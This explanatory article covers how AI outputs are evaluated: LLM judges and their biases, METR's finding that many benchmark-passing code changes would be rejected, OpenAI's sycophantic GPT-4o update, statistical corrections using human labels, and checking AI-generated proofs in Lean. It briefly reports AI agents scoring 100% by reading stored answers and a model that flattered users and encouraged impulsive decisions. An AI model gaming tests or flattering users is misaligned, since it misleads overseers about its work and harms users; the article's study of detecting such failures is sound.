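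A judge can rank outputs in the same order as people and still have a larger average error than a judge that gives every output the same score. If people rate four pieces of code 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5 has the order right but an average error of 1 point. A judge that gives every piece a 3 has an average error of only 0.5 points, though its scores don't distinguish the best piece from the worst.

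Wahi also reports that AI agents scored 100% on a test by reading stored answers, when their real success rate was 68%. These are one practitioner's observations on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are. Wahi would keep LLM judges, which he considers the only way to assess meaning on a large scale, but would let fixed mechanical checks overrule them. One of his safeguards is to plant test cases that cannot be passed legitimately, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

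### When the judge is part of the system

A search engine and the person evaluating it both have to decide how good a result is. According to Thomas and colleagues, evaluation works only if the evaluator can judge results better than the search engine can. Evaluators have traditionally had large advantages. The search engine gets a few keywords and less than a second, while the evaluator gets a description of the task, hours or days to work on it, and human assessors.

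A developer can remove this advantage by building the evaluator into the search engine. The organisers of a 2024 TREC contest used an LLM judge called Umbrela. Two researchers who knew this, Clarke and Dietz, submitted a system that reordered its search results according to Umbrela's labels, and Umbrela gave it a high score.

Dietz and colleagues later measured what would happen if every system did the same. They compared Umbrela's ranking of the contest's 60 best systems with a ranking based on human labels. They then reordered each system's results with Umbrela and compared the rankings again.

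| | Original systems | Results reordered by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between Umbrela's ranking and people's | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders | 8% | 18% |

Among the top 20 reordered systems, tau was only 0.44, so the two rankings put about 28% of pairs in opposite order. Closely matched systems are harder to rank anyway, so circularity may not explain all of that drop.

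The scores became even less reliable than the rankings. Twelve reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, which suggests they had almost no room for improvement. With human labels, they scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

People's labels also showed that reordering with Umbrela improved the search results. Dietz and colleagues therefore encourage developers to build such judges into their systems, as long as they evaluate those systems another way. Their experiment is an extreme case, because every system used exactly the labels that Umbrela later graded with. A system that uses a different judge, or was only trained on Umbrela's labels, would probably benefit less.

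A judge and the system it evaluates can also share errors even when no developer has connected them. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 facts wrong, and the judge is also wrong about one fact in ten. If their errors are independent, the judge misses about 10 of the model's 100 mistakes. If both learned the same falsehoods from the same web pages, it misses all 100. Dietz and colleagues suggest keeping one family of models for evaluation only, which reduces this risk but can't remove it, because different companies' models learn from overlapping texts.

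Adding people doesn't restore independence if they see the model judge's verdict before giving their own. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors tended to adopt a model's answer even when it was demonstrably wrong. They suggest planting false labels among the model's verdicts and rewarding assessors who notice them.

Thomas and colleagues call banning LLM judges a false solution to circularity, because the same problem arises when one doctor helps a search engine sort medical articles and a similarly qualified doctor grades the results. They also object to treating the people who usually label search results as an ideal standard. The best assessor is someone who knows the subject and needed the information. Labels from hired assessors or language models are only guesses at what that person wanted.

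When a language model and a hired assessor disagree, researchers can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. They have to compare both with the judgements of people who had a real need for the information. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier Microsoft study in which a language model agreed with such people more often than hired assessors did. Most of the team work for Microsoft, which uses language models to label results for its Bing search engine, so they have an interest in defending the practice. They acknowledge weaknesses, though, and say that in their experience language models detect spam well but seem poor at evaluating medical text.

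Human assessors have also led researchers to wrong conclusions. In early TREC contests on web search, several teams found that using links between pages didn't help and probably made results worse. Links are extremely useful for web search, but the contest's tasks and its definition of relevance didn't reflect what people do on the web.

Even if a hired assessor and a language model misunderstand queries equally often, the model is less useful as an assessor when it makes the same mistakes as the system under test. The model is more likely than the hired assessor to share the mistakes of a search engine built on a similar model.

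### Code that works but isn't fit to use

An automated test doesn't have a language model's preferences, but it can measure too little. The research organisation METR looked for this problem in open-source software, where a developer or an AI agent submits a change to a project, and volunteers called maintainers merge it, ask for revisions or reject it.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task had taken a maintainer between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none good enough to merge as it stood.

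Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on such tasks. The study was a reason to look more closely, but it wasn't a reliable estimate, because four submissions are very few, the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

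A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI had selected from SWE-bench. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They were not told which changes came from models and which from people.

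The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so they were evidently strict or inconsistent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject acceptable work from people and models equally often.

On average, the models' scores on the automated tests were 35 percentage points higher than the raw rates at which maintainers accepted their work, and 24 points higher than the adjusted rates. Together, these gaps imply that the tests passed a little under 60% of attempts, while maintainers would have accepted a little under a quarter, or about a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed.

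Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't solve the original problem, even though they had passed every test. The shortfall also differed between models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on similar numbers of tasks (60, 61 and 63 respectively), but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the two Claude models'.

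Several features of the study helped the models. Maintainers knew that the code had passed tests, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, the fault that all four passing submissions had shared in 2025. Other features worked against the models. They had one attempt each, while human developers normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes, which would have raised the 68% and so lowered the models' adjusted scores.

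METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Newer models may also do better, since the most recent one in the study dates from 2025. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5), but only 4.1 points a year faster (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available on release.

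Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test to confirm one specific change, not to recognise every valid solution. In METR's sample, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work.

Automated tests are still useful because they can rule out most broken code in seconds, but a 60% pass rate does not mean that the model could finish 60% of a maintainer's work.

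### A fault that nobody was measuring

A maintainer can reject code for a problem that no test covers. People noticed that something was wrong with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the company trusted its metrics instead.

On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. ChatGPT flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

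Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It had also given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of users who had the old version. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, so it had no measurement to support the testers' concern against the favourable results, and it released the model.

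This was partly a conflict between human judgements, since both the users and the testers were people. The users reacted to the answers they received, while the testers compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. A user who is praised for a bad business plan may well click the thumbs-up button, and any harm comes later, when nobody is collecting ratings.

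The user test was also not independent of training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and thumbs-up ratings were also among the test's results. If users tend to reward agreement, as OpenAI believes they sometimes do, training would have made the model more likely to agree with them, and this would have looked like an improvement in the test. Collecting more of the same ratings would then have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

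OpenAI wrote its account a week after the release and described its explanation of the causes as an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and couldn't say how much each contributed. The testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Their vague warning was right this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell from this case how much weight such feelings usually deserve.

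Automated tests are well suited to checking repeatedly for a known fault, but someone has to discover the fault first. Once people had identified sycophancy, OpenAI said it was adding tests for it to its release process, and it can run these on every later model at little cost. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

### The range of opinion and real users

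Even if a judge predicts what most people prefer, its scores can hide how many disagree. Suppose that 60 of every 100 readers prefer short answers and 40 prefer detailed ones. A model that writes short answers would win 60% of human votes against one that writes detailed answers. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite would give the first model a win rate of 100%. The ranking is the same, but a developer who sees the judge's figure may conclude that nobody wants detailed answers and stop offering them.

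If the same language model judges an answer 100 times, its judgements may not vary the way readers' judgements do. Chehbouni and colleagues are particularly concerned about contested questions, such as what counts as hate speech, on which language models tend to agree with each other more than people do. Dietz and colleagues add that a judge may penalise an unusual but valid answer. If every developer tunes models to that judge, such answers could disappear.

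This argument is plausible, but Dietz and colleagues don't measure the effect. They say that would require independent assessors from a range of social and cultural backgrounds. Many human panels also lack that range, and three students from one university may agree for much the same reason that three copies of a model do. Some researchers instruct a language model to answer as different kinds of people, but Dietz and colleagues cite evidence that such role-playing has limitations and advise testing it before relying on it.

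Developers also use language models to simulate users. The model receives a description of a person and a goal, then talks with the system under test. Valence, a company that provides AI coaching for workplace problems, uses simulated conversations to compare versions of its system and an LLM judge to grade the coaching. Human reviewers therefore don't have to read clients' private conversations.

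A simulated user works from a description that gives it a clear goal, which a real user may not have. Thomas and colleagues point out that people searching for information sometimes can't say what they want or aren't fully aware of it. An employee might ask a coach for help with time management when the real difficulty is a hostile manager. A good coach would find this out, but a simulation will test for it only if someone thought to include it. Real users also lose patience, misread answers and leave, and a developer has to know how often they do so to simulate them.

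Valence found that its LLM judge rated the coaching as more effective than human assessors did. It attributes this to a model's tendency to give higher ratings to text like its own. The company now uses different models to write and to grade the conversations, and calibrates the grades against human labels.

Canva's invented searches are a more convincing use of simulation. The company bases them on anonymised statistics about what real users do, and each search has one right answer, so no judge has to decide how satisfied a user would be. Canva also tests promising changes on real users afterwards. The invented searches only have to predict whether a change will help or hurt in those tests, and as long as they do, Canva sees no need to involve people in the first round. A coaching company can't check its simulations so easily, because the same advice may help one employee and harm another.

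## Can a few human judgements correct many cheap ones?

Valence calibrates its LLM judge's grades against human labels. Such corrections use a small human-labelled sample to adjust the judge's average score, but they don't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

Statisticians can calculate fairly precisely how much human work this correction saves. The saving is often disappointingly small. When the model under test is as good as the judge, even a million of the judge's scores can at most double the value of the human labels.

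### Working back from the judge's error rates

A medical screening test misses some patients and raises false alarms for others, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating the share who are ill from the share who test positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

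Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. The formula runs this calculation backwards:

true share = (pass rate + share of bad answers failed − 1) / (share of good answers passed + share of bad answers failed − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

The same judge's error varies with the share of a model's answers that are good. If 25% are good, the judge rates 45% as good. At 75%, its two kinds of mistake cancel out and its figure is correct. At 95%, it rates 87% as good. The judge therefore overrates weak models and underrates the strongest, and a true gap of 20 points between two models shrinks to 12.

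In practice nobody knows the judge's error rates, so the team has to estimate them from calibration labels. Say the judge scores 1,000 answers and people label another 200, half of which are good. The raw pass rate of 60% has a narrow 95% confidence interval, about 57% to 63%, that excludes the true rate. The corrected estimate has a wider interval, about 40% to 60%. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. Their corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the raw intervals almost never did, except at a few pass rates.

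A team with a stock of labelled answers can narrow the interval by changing the mix of good and bad answers it uses. If only 20% of the model's answers are good, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the judge mistakes bad ones for good. Using about 141 bad and 59 good answers, instead of 100 of each, makes the interval about 12% narrower. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten of each kind to roughly estimate the judge's error rates. A team without labelled answers can't choose the mix in advance, because it has to label answers to find out which are bad.

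Lee and colleagues also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes as calibration labels. The correction brought the average error in every model's win rate close to zero, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The corrected estimate can even be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. If the 200 labelled answers were a random sample of the model's output, the team could ignore the judge and report the share that people passed, which is 50%, with an interval of about 43% to 57%. The correction formula doesn't use that share, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates.

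### Measuring the gap directly

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the average gap between people's verdicts and a model judge's, without estimating the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge passes 62% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them and pass 52%, while the judge passes 60% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on that sample is 8 points too high, so the method lowers the overall estimate from 62% to 54%.

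estimate = judge's average on everything + average human-minus-judge gap = 0.62 + (0.52 − 0.60) = 0.54

The same sum can be written as 0.52 + (0.62 − 0.60). This is the human result for the sample plus two points, added because the judge's scores suggest that the sample was slightly worse than the rest.

The precision depends mostly on how much the gap varies from answer to answer:

variance of the estimate = (variance of the judge's verdicts / number of answers judged) + (variance of the gap / number of human labels)

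Suppose people label 200 answers and the judge disagrees with them on 16%, passing 12% that people fail and failing 4% that people pass. The margin of error is then about 5.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the human labels alone. Matching that margin without the judge would take about 315 human labels. If the judge disagreed with people on 30% of answers, however, the difference between their verdicts would vary more than the human labels do, and adding the judge would make the estimate less precise.

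Dorner and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to give the judge's contribution a weight w:

estimate = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the version above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight is roughly the covariance between human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. Here it is 0.7, which gives an estimate of 0.534, about as precise as one from 370 human labels alone, using only 200. With enough labels to estimate the weight well, this version is never less precise than using the human labels alone.

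### What noise in the human labels does

Chaganty and colleagues had used essentially the same weighted correction for word-overlap metrics in 2018, under its statistical name, control variates. A control variate is a quantity that has a known average and rises and falls with the quantity being estimated. The metric's average is known because it can be run on every output for free. Running it only on the outputs that people had rated would add no information.

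Chaganty and colleagues separate two reasons why human ratings vary: outputs really differ in quality, and assessors disagree about the same output. A metric can account for the real differences but can't predict one assessor's lapse of attention. If ρ is the metric's correlation with the average human opinion, and γ is the variance from assessor noise divided by the variance from real differences, the correction multiplies the value of each human rating by

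(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

With ρ = 0.7 and no noise (γ = 0), the factor is 1 / 0.51 = 1.96, so the team needs about half as many ratings. With γ = 1, the factor is only 2 / 1.51 = 1.32, and even a perfect metric would raise it only to 2 / 1 = 2.

Noise of that size was normal in their data. For crowdworkers' ratings of news summaries, γ was 1.23 for fluency, 1.00 for overall quality and 0.61 for redundancy. For the correctness of answers to questions, it was about 0.95. The metrics were also weak, with a correlation of 0.31 in one example. As a result, the correction reduced the number of human ratings needed by 7% to 13%.

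The researchers also estimated that the factor would have been between 1.42 and 1.69 with noiseless assessors and the same metrics. With a perfect metric and the same assessors, they estimated that it would have been between 2.38 and 7.25, depending on the task.

A better annotation task can reduce the noise. When crowdworkers corrected each summary instead of rating it, and the researchers measured how much they had changed, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. In one comparison the factor rose from 1.06 to 1.15. But a correction cost about $0.40 and a rating $0.15. For the same precision relative to the real differences between summaries, the researchers would need about 37% fewer corrections than ratings but would pay about two-thirds more in total. The amount of editing a summary needs is also an imperfect measure of its quality.

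### Why the saving often stops at half

LLM judges predict human opinion much better than the metrics of 2018 did, so larger savings ought to be possible. Dorner and colleagues prove that for the strongest models there is a ceiling. They work with r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels as recorded, noise included. (In Chaganty and colleagues' terms, r² is ρ² / (1 + γ).) With a very large number of judge verdicts, the weighted correction multiplies the value of the human labels by

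1 / (1 − r²)

For pass-or-fail verdicts, no other unbiased method can do better. If the judge agrees with the human standard at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test answers correctly, r² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90, the best case is that the judge catches all ten bad answers and wrongly fails ten good ones. Then r² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, the factor drops to 1.25. A program that passed everything would also be right on 90 answers, but it would not increase the labels' value at all. In general, when the model and the judge are each right on a share b of answers, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at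 most 2b.

A strong model passes nearly every test, so only its rare failures are left to measure. A judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can't reliably identify those failures.

The proof assumes that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task, that labels are drawn uniformly at random, and that the method is unbiased. Relaxing any of these assumptions may offer a way round the limit. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4, so savings can be larger for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Weaker models, which companies may still use because they are cheap, are also easier to evaluate this way. The same limit applies when crowdworkers stand in for experts, so their labels add little to a set of expert ones if their majority verdict is less accurate than the model.

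Dorner and colleagues then calculated the best possible factor on real data from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they treated each judge's answers as the answer key. The factor stayed below 2, and was often much lower, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six chatbots, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

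Replacing the judge's pass-or-fail verdict with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the answer under test raised the factor a little for every model. The factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is more accurate than the judge. All these figures are upper bounds that assume unlimited judge verdicts.

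Newer judges have come closer to the ceiling but have not clearly exceeded it. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and asked whether error-rate correction would beat using the same human labels directly. It does only when r² is above 0.5, the point at which weighted correction doubles the value of the labels. None of the seven judges reached that threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Noise in the human votes limits r² however good the judge is. On AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini exceeded 0.5.

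### When the labelled answers aren't typical

Error-rate correction has an advantage when a team reuses old labels, even though it needs such a good judge to break even. The table uses the judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and a new model whose answers are good half the time. The middle column gives the margin of error if people label a random 200 of the new answers and the judge scores an unlimited number. The last column gives the average estimate if the labels come from an older set in which 70% of answers were good.

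| Method | Margin of error, new random labels | Average estimate, old labels (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Close to zero, but around the wrong value (60%) | 60% |
| People alone | 6.9 points | 70% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 6.0 points | 58% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 5.5 points | 62.5% |
| Error-rate correction | 8.9 points | 50% |

The method that is most precise with good labels is among the worst with old ones, because it relies heavily on the average human score for the labelled answers. Error-rate correction doesn't use that average, so the higher share of good answers in the old set doesn't affect it. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When they kept the true score at 50% and varied the share of good answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, only error-rate correction stayed unbiased.

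The formula is reliable only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may not. Suppose the new model writes longer and more confident answers, and the judge now passes 45% of the bad ones instead of 30%. The judge's overall pass rate is 67.5%, which the formula, using the old error rates, converts to 62.5%. Training a model to score well with a judge tends to cause this kind of change. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones, but this helps only if the team has guessed which feature matters. Having people label a random sample of the new model's answers avoids both problems, but the team must buy new labels for every model.

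### Choosing which outputs people see

A team can also try to get more out of each human label by choosing more carefully which outputs people rate. Kim proposes a two-stage design in which the LLM judge rates every output and people then rate a sample, focusing on the kinds of output where the judge predicts human ratings least accurately. The sample is still random, but the team sets the probability of selecting each output. If people rate one in eight of the outputs that are hard for the judge and one in 15 of the easy ones, each gap between the human and judge ratings counts eight times for a hard output and 15 times for an easy one. Because the team knows these probabilities, the average stays correct even if the judge is poor.

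Kim also gives a formula for planning. To match the precision of n* human ratings, a team with N judge ratings needs to send people a share π of them, where

N / n* = 1 + (1 − r²) × (1 − π) / π

When r² = 0.7, a team with 2,000 judge ratings needs 65 human ratings to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. With 400 judge ratings, it needs about 92. Additional judge ratings help less and less, because the number of human ratings needed can never fall below n* × (1 − r²), which is 60 here.

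Suppose the judge has rated 1,000 outputs, half of a kind where r² is 0.8 and half of a kind where it is 0.3. To match 200 human ratings, people need to rate at least 94 of these outputs, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Sampling both kinds at the same rate takes only slightly more, about 101. A bad allocation, such as 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second, takes 195 ratings to reach the same target. The largest saving over equal sampling that Kim calculates is 12.9%, when r² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other. With 0.6 and 0.3, it is barely 2%. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment, and a team needs a pilot study to estimate r² first.

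Unell and colleagues instead choose outputs to find out how well a judge agrees with people. Their method, Metric Match, draws 20 random subsets of the outputs. It measures how well the judge agrees with several other language models on each subset and on the full set. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to that on the full set. The hope is that a subset typical of how the judge agrees with other models is also typical of how it agrees with people.

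Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings. On average, the error in the estimated agreement was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. But a team would use the method only once, and in single trials it beat a random subset only 54% of the time. With 50 labels it had almost no advantage. It also doesn't estimate how good the model under test is, and a team that reused the labels for prediction-powered inference would lose the guarantee that comes with ordinary random sampling.

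### Accepting a little bias

The factor-two limit covers only unbiased methods, so a team willing to accept some bias may do better. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. With few human labels, this method can produce implausible error rates, so they restrict those rates to a range calculated from the human labels. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled failures, the method would allow only detection rates between roughly 67% and 87%.

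In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly what collecting 10% more labels would achieve. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reduction to about 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the chatbot answers. Matching the chatbot result would otherwise take about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

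The range may exclude the true error rate, which would bias the estimate. When failures are rare, the rate of false alarms matters most. If 2% of outputs fail, one extra false alarm per 100 sound outputs adds about one percentage point to the judge's reported failure rate, half as much as all the real failures together. Shen and colleagues prove that a fixed wrong assumption about the judge can improve the estimate when there are few labels, because the estimate varies less, but makes it worse when there are many, because the bias remains. The proof doesn't cover their own ranges, which adapt to the data.

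### When to discard the judge's scores

To use these methods, researchers need to know whether their judge is good enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers rules of thumb based on simulations, and a free program, evalstats, that applies the corrections. It recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, it recommends either discarding the judge's scores and analysing the human labels alone, or improving the judge and testing it on other data. It also recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each model or condition being compared. With fewer than 15 for each, evalstats gives no corrected results.

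The number of human labels that a corrected study is worth is

effective labels = human labels / (1 − r² × (1 − human labels / all outputs))

With 30 human labels among 300 outputs and a judge with an r² of 0.4, the effective number of human labels is 30 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 47. With an r² of 0.2, it is about 37. In simulations, a judge with an r² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.5 on average, while a judge with an r² of 0.2 sometimes multiplied it by only 1.06.

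Arawjo shows that uncorrected model scores can mislead, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models graded the essays, and their average score agreed with two human raters well enough to satisfy most reviewers (kappa 0.66). A standard test on the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had marked one topic too high and another slightly too low. After a correction using 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time, the intended rate.

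Analysing only the 30 human ratings per topic would also have avoided the mistake. But the correction gives a better chance of finding differences that do exist. In simulations with three conditions, it raised that chance by about nine percentage points on average over the human labels alone.

The correction works only if people label a random sample of the outputs, or a sample in which each output's chance of selection is known. If they label the first 50 outputs, or the ones that look interesting, the gap they find between the two kinds of judgement may not hold for the rest. When models are compared on the same questions, people should label every model's answer to each sampled question.

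A team must also tune its judge on different outputs from the ones it uses for the correction. Suppose a judge overrates answers by eight points, and the team rewrites its instructions until the gap on the 30 labelled answers shrinks to two. If the new wording happens to suit those 30 answers and the judge is no better on the rest, the correction will subtract two points when it should subtract eight. Perfect agreement can also mislead. If the judge matches people on all 30 labels, the formulas give zero error and zero uncertainty, although a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would match all 30 about one time in five. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labels per condition, with the judge slightly too high on one and slightly too low on the other, and disclosing this in the paper.

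No correction can improve on the human standard. If the human panel overlooks false statements, correcting an accurate model judge towards the panel's scores will make the judge's average score less accurate.

Even with a sound panel and a usable judge, it may be better to use human labels alone. If a study has only 100 outputs and people have already labelled 50, a judge with an r² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of about 12 labels, and it may be simpler to have people label the rest. The savings on labels also have to cover the cost of designing the judge. Suppose the design costs $4,000, a human label costs $8.33, and using the judge makes each human label as informative as 1.5 labels without it. The judge then breaks even only in a study that would otherwise need about 1,440 labels. If labels cost five times as much, it breaks even at about 290.

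## What happens when outputs are too hard or too many for people to check?

Correcting a judge's scores with a few human labels works only if people can label those few outputs correctly. Sometimes there are too few qualified people, as when one oncologist has to check 5,000 treatment plans, and more money or time helps. In other cases, people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one however long they look, and adding reviewers raises confidence in the result without correcting the mistake.

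Lack of time and lack of expertise are easy to confuse, because both lead people to approve wrong answers. Giving the same people more time helps to distinguish them, since only those who had the expertise but were rushed should improve. In mathematics, computers can now do part of the checking without either limit, which makes it easier to see what is left for people.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

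On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computing as three hours of the ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

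Reading the results takes far more work. If a specialist needs 40 hours to check a manuscript, checking 722 manuscripts would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. Checking a random sample would be enough to estimate what share of the manuscripts are correct, but it wouldn't help a mathematician who needs to know whether a particular theorem is true before building on it.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Errors can spread because the papers build on each other. For example, a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which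 equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other papers in the release.

A trained mathematician can recognise a sign error once someone points to the line, so the problem was a shortage of readers, not of ability. None of the three withdrawn papers came with code that a computer could check. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the most popular proof-checking program among mathematicians.

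### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a program such as Lean to check it against the basic rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

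If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to follow the argument to know that the conclusion holds, but someone still has to check that the conclusion is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but omits the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

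A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement has no exceptions, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. The proof is valid but has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

Some formal statements take far more work to read than others. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which people have checked carefully. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. According to the Xena post, its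 writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but the proof is less reassuring about mistakes that make the theorem too easy.

The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have thought it did.

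Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness, meaning its guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. By 12 November nobody had systematically run all the recommended checks on OpenAI's release, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

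Checking nine lines is still far less work than checking 199 pages. People who could not follow the proof may also be able to read the statement and check it.

A proof in Lean doesn't show whether a theorem matters. Leech and colleagues assessed prominent results one at a time for significance, originality, practical uses, and whether they would lead to further work. They called the zeta result unprecedented in significance but judged that it had no practical value, because it only removes randomness from some algorithms that are already fast. They also count 90 of the problems among the "top 500" in mathematics, but AI models compiled that list, so it is weak evidence of what mathematicians care about.

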